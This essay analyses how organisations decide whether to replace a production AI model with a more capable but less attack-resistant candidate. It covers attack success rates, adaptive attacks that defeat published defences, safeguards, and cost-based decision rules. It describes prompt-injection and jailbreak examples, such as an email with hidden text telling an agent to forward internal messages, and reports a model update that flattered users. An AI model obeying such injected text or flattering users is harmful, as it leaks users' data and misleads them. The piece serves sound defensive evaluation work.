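# Deciding whether to deploy a more capable but less attack-resistant AI model

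## What is being decided and how resistance to attack is measured

An organisation that runs an AI product occasionally replaces the model inside it. The model in use is the production model, and the newly trained one that might replace it is the candidate model. The organisation usually considers a candidate because it does its tasks better. Adversarial robustness is how reliably a model behaves correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Sometimes the candidate is less robust than the production model, or nobody has yet shown that it is as robust. The organisation then has to decide whether to release it anyway, hold it back, or release it with extra protections.

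Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, illustrates the choice with two hypothetical self-driving systems. The first crashes once in a million miles under normal conditions. The second crashes once in a hundred thousand miles but is harder to fool, because it ignores certain cues, such as reflections of light in some kinds of weather, that help with driving but that an attacker could exploit. Hoffman thinks a developer could reasonably pick the first system if few people have the means and motive to attack it, and the second if the threat is much higher. That seems right as far as it goes. But while a developer can count crashes per mile by driving, there is no equally simple way to count how often attacks would succeed, because attackers react to whatever the developer builds.

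### How one model replaces another

Engineers first test the candidate offline by running it on stored tasks, away from users. If it does well, they may move to a shadow deployment. AWS's *Continuous deployment*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes this as sending live requests to both models but returning only the older model's answers to users. In a canary release, the candidate handles a small portion of real traffic, which grows while engineers watch for trouble. An A/B test also splits the traffic, to compare the two models' results. After full release, the candidate handles every request. Rollback means returning to the earlier version, and AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes software that can do this automatically.

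OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested, released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI usually began by testing a candidate model offline on mathematics, coding and conversation. Staff experts tried each candidate themselves, and safety tests, mostly about direct harm by malicious users, could block a launch. A small number of users then tried the candidate in an A/B test. OpenAI began the full rollout of the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. They changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) that night, and on Monday they began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

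The episode involved no attack, but it shows the limits of live testing as a way to measure robustness. The test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A company can learn something from these signals about how useful people find a model, although here even that was misleading. OpenAI launched the update because users in the test liked it, even though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The same signals provide almost no information about robustness, because few people in a small test are attackers, and someone whose assistant has quietly forwarded a private document to a stranger may never find out. Rolling back the model protects later users but does not recover a document that has already been sent. Most of the evidence about attacks therefore has to come from tests before release.

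### Three kinds of attack

Those tests need a threat model, which is a statement of who attacks, what they can control and what counts as success. Threat models differ a good deal between the kinds of AI system that organisations replace.

The usual way to attack a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, is to alter its input. Hoffman describes an image classifier that has learned to tell wolves from huskies by the presence of snow, because its training photographs showed wolves in snow and huskies without it. Someone who discovers this can make the classifier label a husky as a wolf by adding a snow-like pattern to the picture. Researchers have shown the same kind of attack on spam filters and malware detectors, where an attacker has more to gain.

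In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material read by an agent, a model that takes actions on a user's behalf. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, its published account of how it tested the model, gives the example of a user asking an agent to summarise an email. The email contains hidden text directing the agent to send recent internal messages to an outsider.

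In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. If a homework tutor has been trained not to write pupils' essays, a pupil who gets one by posing as a teacher in need of a sample answer has jailbroken it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which override the designer's intent, from prompt injections, which override the user's. Jailbreaks mostly aim to produce harmful content, whereas prompt injections harm particular users by leaking their data or acting in their name.

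### What testers count

Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that a model completes correctly. Over-refusal, which means declining or interrupting legitimate work because it looks dangerous, lowers utility.

For classifiers, testers can define resistance quite exactly. They fix a limit on how far an attacker may alter an input, for instance a maximum change in the brightness of any pixel. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every alteration within that limit. For a classifier f, a limit ε, and n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ:

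robust accuracy = (number of inputs i for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ within ε of xᵢ) ÷ n

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and no alteration within the limit changes its answer for 600 of those 950. Its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 60%. Robust accuracy never exceeds ordinary accuracy, because an attacker can leave an input unchanged. True robust accuracy is often lower than the measured figure, because testers cannot try every alteration and usually count the inputs still labeled correctly after the attacks they tried.

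A limit of this kind makes little sense for an agent that reads email. The injected text can be a line or a page, in any language, and it doesn't matter how much it differs from some original email. Testers of language models mostly report the attack success rate (ASR) instead, which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. They can calculate it per attempt or per scenario, where a scenario is one task paired with one malicious goal. For coding agents, Anthropic allowed 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and published both figures, which can differ widely. If every attempt succeeds in one scenario and none succeeds in the other 39, the rate per attempt is 2.5%, although the attacker has broken only one scenario. An attacker who succeeds exactly once in each scenario has broken all 40, but the rate per attempt is only 0.5%.

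### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this gives 63%. An attacker who gets 100 attempts will therefore succeed more often than not against a model that withstands 99% of single attempts.

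Measured rates climb more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, is from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It reports that the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, while independent attempts would give practically 100%.

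The reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty, so a failed attempt at one scenario is some evidence that the next attempt at it will fail too. Suppose attempts succeed 2% of the time on half the scenarios in a test and never on the other half. The average is 1%, as before, but after a hundred attempts at each scenario the attacker has broken about 87% of the first half and none of the second, or 43% overall instead of 63%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses jailbreak experiments that showed the same slow climb: averaged over many prompts, the negative logarithm of the success rate shrank as a power of the number of attempts, k. The average rises slowly because the easy prompts are broken early and the remaining ones are harder to break.

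The formula can also underestimate the risk. It assumes that p is constant, but an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack based on the target's responses, may be much more likely to succeed on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. However, each extra attempt also gives the defender another chance to notice. The formula is most useful as a warning that a small chance of success per attempt can become a large one over many attempts. To get an actual figure, testers have to run the k attempts, and an ASR reported without k is almost meaningless.

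### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The easiest test is to run a file of known attacks against each new model. Every model faces the same attacks, but the comparison can mislead because developers also know the attacks and train against them. A model can learn to withstand the ones in the file while remaining open to others. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) argue in *AutoPI* that a model is only as robust as its resistance to the most effective technique, since an attacker needs only one that works. A test that omits that technique will overstate the model's robustness, however many attacks it contains.

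Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how large the overstatement can be. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose an attack method and ran it in a loop that proposed attacks, scored the responses, kept the attacks that came closest and revised them. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of attacks then succeeded. Two defences that mark or repeat the trusted part of the prompt had held the success rates of a benchmark's fixed attacks to as low as 1%, but the adaptive search raised both rates above 95%. The team deliberately gave its attackers ample computing power, so these figures show that the defences can fail, but not how much effort an ordinary criminal would need.

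CAISI's experiment comes closer to a replacement decision. Anthropic had upgraded its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, and the new version resisted previously tested injections much better than the old one. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against the upgraded version on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. Against this version, the strongest old attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. An organisation with only the old attacks would have recorded a clear gain in robustness. That gain may have been real, but CAISI gives no matching figure for new attacks developed against the older version. Finding out would require searching for attacks on each model separately, with equal effort. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar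 practice at Google DeepMind, which continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

The source of a fixed set of attacks can also bias the comparison. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. A set of attacks that testers collected from a less robust model will therefore make a more robust one look safer than it is. If they collected the attacks from the production model, that model has already failed against every one, so the comparison favors any candidate.

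Adaptive tests have weaknesses too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low ASR on fixed attacks had ASRs of up to 50% under adaptive ones. However, the fixed figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive figure from 40 that the researchers describe as a vulnerable subset, so the choice of cases may explain some of the gap. A low adaptive figure is even harder to interpret. In *RAISED* (2026), a study of a defence against injection, the automated attacker never earned any reward to learn from in most configurations. The researchers declined to count this in the defence's favour, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

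That caution matters more now that some models have become hard to break. In 2026, Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5, and none succeeded in more than 6.2% of the scenarios, far below the success rates attackers reached in 2025. The model may be that robust, or the attackers may have missed attacks that work. The same paper cites a Google DeepMind result for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With 150 attempts, a general adaptive attacker failed to break the model in 60% of scenarios. An attacker restricted to one particular technique failed in only 36%, because it found many attacks that the general one had missed.

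### When a low rate means little

A test saturates when models score at or near the best possible result. Anthropic stopped reporting one prompt-injection benchmark in 2026 because its models had done so for several releases, "leaving little signal" to tell one from the next. If no attack succeeds in 100 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% and another with a rate of 2% can therefore both show no successful attacks, even though the second is twenty times as easy to attack.

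A model can also have a low attack success rate because it does less. Suppose two agents must work through 100 web pages, each containing an injection. The first gets lost and reaches only 50 pages, following 5 injections, while the second reaches all 100 and follows 8. The first agent looks safer if we divide by all 100 pages (5% against 8%), but less safe if we divide by the number of injections each agent encountered (10% against 8%). Anthropic used the second method for browser agents in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, because models of different ability encounter different numbers of injections. This method is better for measuring a model's resistance, but not obviously for measuring expected damage, since an agent that gets further exposes its user to more hostile text.

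Refusals have the same effect in jailbreak tests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that much of one model's apparent advantage against adaptive search came from declining to engage at all. On attacks that rely on persuasion, a gap between the two models remained even among the prompts that each had answered, and the researchers treated it as a real fall in resistance from one model to the next. Testers who measure ASR without measuring utility on similar-looking legitimate requests cannot tell a difference in resistance from a difference in how often the models refuse.

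### The bare model and the deployed system

So far "the model" has meant both the bare model and the deployed system. The bare model is the model without the protections a product adds. The deployed system is the model with its filters, monitors, permissions and system prompt. A safeguard is any protection outside the model's ordinary output, such as a classifier that blocks or reroutes requests.

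The verdict can depend on whether the models are tested alone or with the safeguards used in deployment. In the browser tests in its Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic allowed ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against its model Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, a roughly thirtyfold difference. With safeguards that inspect incoming material and block dangerous actions, no attempts succeeded against either model.

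Both reviewers have a point. The product in that test always runs with some safeguards, so the scores without safeguards describe a configuration that its users don't encounter. But two scores of zero are a saturated result, which hides how much more one model depends on the safeguards than the other. The difference reappears if an attacker gets around the safeguards, or if another company builds on the same model without them.

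Safeguards also reduce utility. Damianakis and Psounis put three safeguards around an open-weight model and replayed injections that had worked on the unprotected model. Between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again, which is a lower bound because the attacker did not adapt. The share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. A tester who measures ASR on the deployed system but utility on the bare model misses this loss and combines scores from two different systems.

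It is sometimes unclear which model produced an answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI in June 2026, describes the trouble outside evaluators had with Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, a filter sent flagged prompts to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and the coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. Through the programming interface, the same flag produced a refusal, so evaluators had to decide whether to score the task as a failure or retry it on the older model.

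## Decision rules, applied to one worked example

Suppose a company runs an assistant that reads customers' email and acts on it. The production model completes 80% of legitimate tasks, and 1% of prompt injections succeed against it. The candidate completes 88% of tasks, but 3% of injections succeed. Both attack success rates are for a single attempt, and for now we assume that all four measurements are exact.

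The candidate would complete 80 more tasks per thousand than the production model, but it would also let 20 more attacks per thousand succeed. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm a successful one does, neither of which the four numbers measure. Some decision rules avoid the need for these quantities by setting a limit on robustness, while others require the company to estimate them. In the formulas below, u is utility and s is the ASR, and the subscripts 0 and 1 refer to the production model and the candidate.

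### Accepting only a candidate that is worse at nothing

The most cautious rule is to accept the candidate only if it is a Pareto improvement, meaning that no measure gets worse and at least one gets better:

u₁ ≥ u₀ and s₁ ≤ s₀, with at least one of the two strictly better

The candidate fails this rule because its ASR is higher than the production model's. The production model completes fewer tasks, so it doesn't dominate the candidate either. If both models were new, the rule wouldn't settle the choice. Since the candidate would replace a model already in use, the company keeps the current one.

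This rule is attractive because nobody has to decide how many completed tasks are worth one leaked inbox. It is also arguably fairer, because a customer whose messages leak may gain nothing from the extra tasks the assistant completes for other people.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a practical version of such rules for software that modifies itself. Developers write each gate, a set of pass-or-fail tests, before they build the feature it protects. Every later change must also pass all earlier gates. One gate requires that no injected instruction causes a real action. The number of tests grew from 122 to 563 over successive releases.

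The Pareto rule becomes very hard to satisfy as the number of measures grows. Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the production model on ten independent measures, and each measurement has some random error. The candidate has an even chance of looking worse on any one measure, so it gets through all ten without looking worse on any of them only about once in a thousand tests. The rule also doesn't account for the size of a change. A candidate that completed 99% of tasks with an ASR of 1.01% would fail.

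### Setting a ceiling on attack success

Under a ceiling, the company chooses the most useful model among those whose ASR is low enough:

maximise u, subject to s ≤ c

With a ceiling of 2%, only the production model qualifies. With a ceiling of 3%, both models qualify, and the company deploys the candidate because its utility is higher. With a ceiling of 0.5%, neither qualifies, and the company has to add protections or switch the assistant off.

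That last result is the best argument for a ceiling. Comparing the model in use with a ceiling can reveal that it was too easy to attack all along, which the Pareto rule can never do because it takes that model as the standard. Someone outside the engineering team, such as a customer or a regulator, can also set the ceiling before there is any candidate to argue about.

However, the ceiling rule gives no credit for reducing ASR below the ceiling. A model with 88.1% utility and a 1.9% ASR would beat one with 88.0% and 0.1%, which seems perverse. The ceiling also means little unless the testing method is fixed. If attackers get ten independent attempts instead of one, the production model's ASR is 9.6% and the candidate's is 26%, both well above the 2% ceiling. Developers who want their model to pass have a reason to test it with few attempts and weak attacks.

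### Allowing a small loss of robustness

A non-inferiority margin, set in advance, is the largest loss of robustness a candidate can show and still be accepted. Medical researchers use such margins to test whether a drug that is cheaper or easier to take is nearly as effective as the standard one. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this approach when a candidate has practical advantages that the test doesn't measure. Here the test measures robustness, and the advantage is utility.

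If the margin is m, the company accepts the candidate when it can be confident that

s₁ − s₀ < m

The candidate's ASR is two percentage points higher than the production model's, so it fails if the margin is one point but could pass if the margin is three. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) advises setting the margin before seeing the data, at the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and making it smaller where a wrong action would be especially harmful. Even a margin of one percentage point can allow a large relative increase. If the production model's ASR is 1%, that margin permits almost twice as many successful attacks.

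A team can easily apply this rule backwards by accepting any candidate that shows no statistically significant loss of robustness. Collecting less data then makes a less robust candidate more likely to pass. Suppose the company runs 100 attacks on each model, and one succeeds against the production model and three against the candidate. The difference is not statistically significant, so the team would release the candidate, even though the test was far too small to show that the two models are about equally robust.

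Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compared the two versions by simulation. They divided a test into slices, such as languages or customer groups, and set a tolerance for each. In one setting, with 32 slices of 512 examples each, the candidate's loss exceeded the tolerance on one slice. The lax rule, which releases a candidate unless the test detects harm, released this one 99.7% of the time. The proper non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that every loss is within tolerance, released it 2.6% of the time. Most of those releases would have done little damage, because the loss was 0.022 against a tolerance of 0.020. But the lax rule can also miss large losses. In another calculation, where the true loss was four times the tolerance and the measurement was noisy, it still released the candidate 56% of the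 time, compared with less than 0.1% for the proper test.

The proper test needs a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and tried to certify updated versions, allowing accuracy to drop by at most three points on each digit. The procedure rejected every candidate and kept the old model, even in a follow-up where the candidates were more accurate on average. The certification data contained only 35 to 37 examples of each digit. With 36 examples and their general-purpose bound, a candidate would have to score about 38 points higher than the old model to prove that it was no more than three points worse, but the old model was already about 95% accurate.

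Developers usually have many versions of a candidate to choose from, and the more they test, the more likely it is that a harmful one passes by chance. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed an ordinary 5% test, at least one got through 97.5% of the time. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Developers can also pick one candidate using separate data and test only that one.

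Small losses can also add up. If the ASR starts at 1% and each of five successive releases raises it by 0.9 points, every release passes a rule that allows a one-point increase, but the ASR reaches 5.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing each release to a fixed reference model or setting a limit on the total loss.

At Spotify, a product change must improve at least one success metric and pass a non-inferiority test on every guardrail metric (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, 2024). The non-inferiority test checks that a metric has not worsened by more than a set margin. For example, an experiment meant to increase music listening might have podcast listening as a guardrail. Spotify also checks for signs that any metric has got worse or that the experiment has gone wrong. The email company could use utility as its success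 metric and ASR as a guardrail.

Unlike Spotify's users, attackers can change their behavior to defeat guardrails. The statistical guarantees of a non-inferiority test cover only new examples drawn in the same way as the test examples. Passing therefore shows that the candidate resists the tested kinds of attack nearly as well as the production model, but it may be less robust to other kinds.

### Ranking by a combined score

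A company can instead combine utility and robustness into one number. The simplest choice is to multiply utility by the share of attacks that fail:

score = u × (1 − s)

The production model scores 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.792 and the candidate scores 0.88 × 0.97 = 0.854, so the candidate wins. Net Resilient Performance, a score for comparing suppliers' models, has this form.

Combining the measures into a single score always produces a ranking, and nobody can quietly choose which measure to emphasise after seeing the results. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that such a score prevents contradictory results. But they point out that designing a good one takes long research and broad agreement within a company, and that experimenters may struggle to understand a complicated one.

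The multiplication also contains an assumption about costs. The score equals the share of tasks completed safely if every task comes with one attack and a successful attack does no harm beyond spoiling that task. For an email assistant, these assumptions greatly overstate how often attacks occur and greatly understate the harm they do, and the two errors don't reliably cancel out. Under this score, the candidate would keep its lead until its ASR reached 10%, ten times that of the production model, whether a successful attack cost the company $2 or $50,000.

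### Minimising expected cost

The company can put those costs into the calculation openly. Let v be the value of a completed task, L the loss from a successful attack, and a the number of attacks per task. On average, each task is then worth

v × u − a × s × L

The candidate is better if the value of its extra completed tasks exceeds the cost of the extra successful attacks:

v × (u₁ − u₀) > a × L × (s₁ − s₀)

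Dividing both sides by L × (s₁ − s₀) gives the break-even attack rate:

a* = v × (u₁ − u₀) ÷ [L × (s₁ − s₀)]

Suppose a completed task is worth $2 and a successful attack costs $500. The break-even rate is (2 × 0.08) ÷ (500 × 0.02) = 0.016, or 16 attacks per 1,000 tasks. At that rate, both models net $1,520 per 1,000 tasks. The company should release the candidate if attacks are rarer than this and keep the production model if they are more common. If a successful attack costs $50,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.00016, or 1 attack in 6,250 tasks.

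This is the only rule so far that takes into account everything that should matter. The company can use it without precise estimates, because it only needs to know whether the attack rate is above or below the break-even rate. If it expects between 1 and 10 attacks per 1,000 tasks and a loss of at most $500 per successful attack, the candidate is the better choice throughout that range. If the loss could be $2,000, the break-even rate is 4 per 1,000, which falls within the range, so the company has to find out more.

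*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) reports a check of this kind for software that decides how to respond to odd sensor readings. The researchers recalculated expected cost for 144 combinations of inputs, in which attacks caused 0.5% to 10% of the deviations and a missed attack cost 20 to 600 units. One of their proposed methods had the lowest expected cost in every combination, but it was not always the same one. They had left out the cost of the damage an attack does while operators wait for more data, and they found that even a fairly small cost of this kind could change the choice.

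The attack rate is usually the hardest input to estimate. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched about 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 page in 124,000. An agent that read ten random pages per task would encounter an injection about once every 12,400 tasks. That is below the break-even rate of 1 in 6,250, so the candidate would be the better choice even if each successful attack cost $50,000.

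Many of these injections were also fairly harmless. Some site owners wanted to identify automated visitors or stop AI systems from copying their content, and the most common template told the model to return random numbers. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing a sample of the injections, commercial closed models followed the hidden instruction in 0.6% of trials and small open models in 4.2%.

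But the search could find only injections that used phrases on its list, and agents do not read random pages. An email assistant is especially exposed because anyone can write to its user. The rate on the public web is therefore some evidence that attacks were rare in late 2025, when the pages were collected, but it could be far below the rate for a particular product.

### When attackers respond to the model

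The break-even calculation assumes that the company would face as many attacks with the candidate as with the production model. It may face more with the candidate, because people who attack for profit have more reason to do so when attacks are more likely to succeed. Google's security researchers also searched the public web for injections and found that malicious ones were mostly crude but had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They expect further increases, partly because more capable AI systems are more valuable targets. If so, both the candidate's higher utility and its weaker resistance could attract attackers.

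Suppose attack frequency is proportional to the ASR, so the candidate attracts three times as many attacks as the production model. Each attack on the production model has an expected loss of 0.01 × $500 = $5. The candidate would face three attacks in its place, with a total expected loss of 3 × 0.03 × $500 = $45, or $40 more. The candidate's extra tasks are worth $0.16 per task, so the break-even rate is 0.16 ÷ 40 = 0.004. The company should now release the candidate only if the production model receives fewer than 4 attacks per 1,000 tasks, instead of 16. At $50,000 per successful attack, the limit falls from 1 in 6,250 tasks to 1 in 25,000. The agent that reads ten random web pages per task meets an injection in 1 task out of 12,400, which is below the old limit but above the new one, so the company should now keep the production model for that agent.

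Attackers could respond more abruptly. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) models an attacker who pays c for each attempt, gains G if at least one succeeds, and chooses the number of attempts that maximises expected profit. The attacker makes no attempts if the chance of success per attempt is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G), which is close to c/G when c is small compared with G. Above that threshold, the number of attempts rises steeply as the chance of success increases, then eventually falls because an attacker needs few attempts against a very weak system.

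Suppose an attempt on the email assistant costs the attacker $2 and a success is worth $100. The threshold is then just under 2%. A first attempt against the production model has an expected gain of $1, less than its cost, so it isn't worth making. Against the candidate, the expected gain is $3, and the formula gives an optimum of about 14 attempts, with roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one succeeds. If one such attacker turned up per 1,000 tasks, the company would expect to lose about $170, slightly more than the $160 gained from the candidate's extra tasks.

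Before the switch, this company's logs would have contained no attacks by people with these costs and gains. An analyst who put the observed attack rate into the break-even formula would have concluded that the candidate was safe to release. The example also gives a better basis for a ceiling than picking a round number. If most attackers give up when success rates are below 2%, an increase from 1% to 3% matters much more than one from 3% to 5%.

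Ebel and Mitra assume that attackers know the success rate, act rationally and make independent attempts. Real attackers will often be slow to notice that a company has changed its model, and some have motives other than money, so the exact threshold should not be taken too seriously. Still, it seems hard to avoid the general point that past attack rates may be a poor guide to how often a less resistant model will be attacked.

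### Preparing for the worst attacker

If nobody can estimate the attack rate, the company can plan for the most damaging attacker in its threat model. For each model, it works out the result when that attacker does their worst, and then chooses the model with the better result:

choose the model that maximises [the lowest net value that any attacker in the threat model can cause]

Suppose the worst attacker can make 100 independent attempts. The probability that at least one succeeds is 63% against the production model and 95% against the candidate. If the loss from a successful attack is large compared with the value of the extra tasks, the company should keep the production model, although that model is also at high risk from this attacker.

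The rule gives strange results when the attacker has no limits. With 1,000 attempts, an attacker is almost certain to succeed against either model, so the difference in robustness no longer affects the comparison, and the candidate wins because it completes more tasks. A company that assumes an all-powerful attacker will therefore conclude either that it should deploy neither model or that it may as well deploy the less robust one.

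Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, makes a related criticism of the view that a secure system must withstand every possible attack. Most internet users avoid constant harm even though many ignore basic precautions, which would not be true if anything short of complete protection were useless. Herley notes that there are about two billion users, so even two million attackers could not give each of them persistent individual attention. Criminals who want money also have to find profitable victims and turn access into cash, which is often harder than breaking in. Someone with a stolen bank password, for instance, needs an accomplice to receive the transfer, because banks reverse fraudulent payments.

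AI agents may weaken some of these constraints. Herley calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many victims costs hardly any more. Prompt injection can fit this description because one injection on a popular page can reach every agent that visits it. An agent that can make payments also saves the attacker much of the work of getting money out. Mascellino reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments, which are much harder to reverse than bank transfers.

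Herley accepts the stricter standard for high-assurance systems, and planning for the worst attacker seems to make most sense there. If one successful attack could cause a disaster, a small average loss per task is little reassurance. The threat model still needs a limit on what the attacker can do. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) expresses this limit in money by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many forbidden requests. If testing finds none, the researchers report a minimum cost at 95% confidence. A company can compare that figure with what its worst attacker could afford. But the estimate assumes the attacker tries a prepared set of jailbreaks in random order, and an attacker who learns from each failure might spend much less.

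### Adding a safeguard

Suppose the company can also buy a filter that stops 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed but blocks 2% of legitimate tasks. With the filter, the candidate completes 0.88 × 0.98 = 86.2% of tasks and has an ASR of 3% × 0.2 = 0.6%. The production model, as customers currently use it, completes 80% of tasks with an ASR of 1%, so the filtered candidate is better on both measures and satisfies even the Pareto rule.

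But the company could also put the same filter on the production model. That would reduce its utility to 78.4% and its ASR to 0.2%, and neither model would then dominate the other. The table shows all four options, assuming that a successful attack costs $500 and the filter is free to run. N is the number of attacks per 1,000 tasks.

| Option | Tasks completed | ASR (one attempt) | Net value per 1,000 tasks |
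|---|---|---|---|
| Production model | 80.0% | 1.0% | $1,600 − $5N |
| Production model with filter | 78.4% | 0.2% | $1,568 − $1N |
| Candidate | 88.0% | 3.0% | $1,760 − $15N |
| Candidate with filter | 86.2% | 0.6% | $1,725 − $3N |

With fewer than about 3 attacks per 1,000 tasks, the candidate without the filter is best, because the filter blocks more value than it protects. Between 3 and 78 attacks, the candidate with the filter is best. Above 78, the production model with the filter is best. The company's current setup, the production model without a filter, is never the best option.

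Whether to add the filter to the production model before the comparison depends on what the company wants to know. To find out whether customers will be better off than they are today, it should compare the filtered candidate with the current product. To choose between the models, it should filter both if the filter works with both. Otherwise the candidate's results will include an improvement that the company could have had without changing models. If the filter can't work with the production model, for example because it relies on signals from inside the candidate, comparing the filtered candidate with the unfiltered production model is also fair.

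Using the filter on both models still helps the candidate, raising the break-even rate from 16 attacks per 1,000 tasks with no filters to 78. The filter removes the same proportion of successful attacks from each model, so it removes more from the candidate, which had more to begin with.

These results assume that the filter keeps stopping 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but attackers will try to get around it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on". If attackers adapt until the filter stops only 20%, the candidate's ASR rises to 2.4%. The candidate then no longer dominates the unfiltered production model and again fails a 2% ceiling. The break-even rate with filters on both models falls from 78 to about 20 attacks per 1,000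 tasks. The filter has to stop at least two-thirds of otherwise successful attacks to keep the candidate's ASR at or below the unfiltered production model's 1%. The company should therefore test the filter against adaptive attackers before relying on it.

### Whether most businesses need robust models

A more general version of the expected-cost argument concludes that most companies shouldn't pay for robustness at all. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary classifier with one that developers have trained to resist attacks. Their model has these variables:

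- A is the accuracy of the ordinary classifier.
- z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, so the robust classifier has an accuracy of A − z.
- p is the share of predictions in which someone is attacking.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error, and cₐ is the cost of an error caused by an attack.
- D is the extra cost of building the robust classifier.

Every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds. The robust classifier resists manipulation but still makes its usual share of mistakes on attacked inputs. Ignoring D, the two have equal expected costs when

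cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If the two kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to z = pA. For a classifier with 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of predictions, robustness justifies losing at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate. When the three researchers wrote, robust training often reduced accuracy by more than that. It could also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and including D weakens the case for robustness further. The researchers therefore advise most companies not to build a robust model.

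The version in the 2025 AIES conference proceedings keeps this model. Its later equations contain slips, including a missing z and a minus sign that should be a plus, but the result for equal costs is correct.

That result depends heavily on the equal costs, as Raff and colleagues recognise. They give the example of a wrongly approved loan. An ordinary borrower might return the money or be made to by a court, while a fraudster might already have moved it abroad, so the costs could differ by orders of magnitude. Writing R for cₐ ÷ cₙ, the equation gives the largest accuracy loss worth accepting as

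z = pRA ÷ (1 − p + pR)

Suppose an ordinary error costs $2 and an error caused by an attack costs $500, so R is 250. If attacks occur in 1% of predictions, the robust classifier would be worth a loss of 68 points of accuracy instead of 0.95. If they occur in 1 prediction out of 124,000, the rate at which Khodayari and colleagues found injections on web pages, it would be worth a loss of only 0.2 points. The recommendation therefore holds even with very unequal costs if attacks are rare enough, but not if attacks are both costly and fairly common.

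Raff and colleagues also argue that companies can often reduce the risk without changing the model. In one of their cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool a facial recognition system at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million. They suggest a better way of checking identity, such as fingerprints or registration in person. But they think robustness should be a priority for governments, for banks, and for companies whose models are built into other companies' products.

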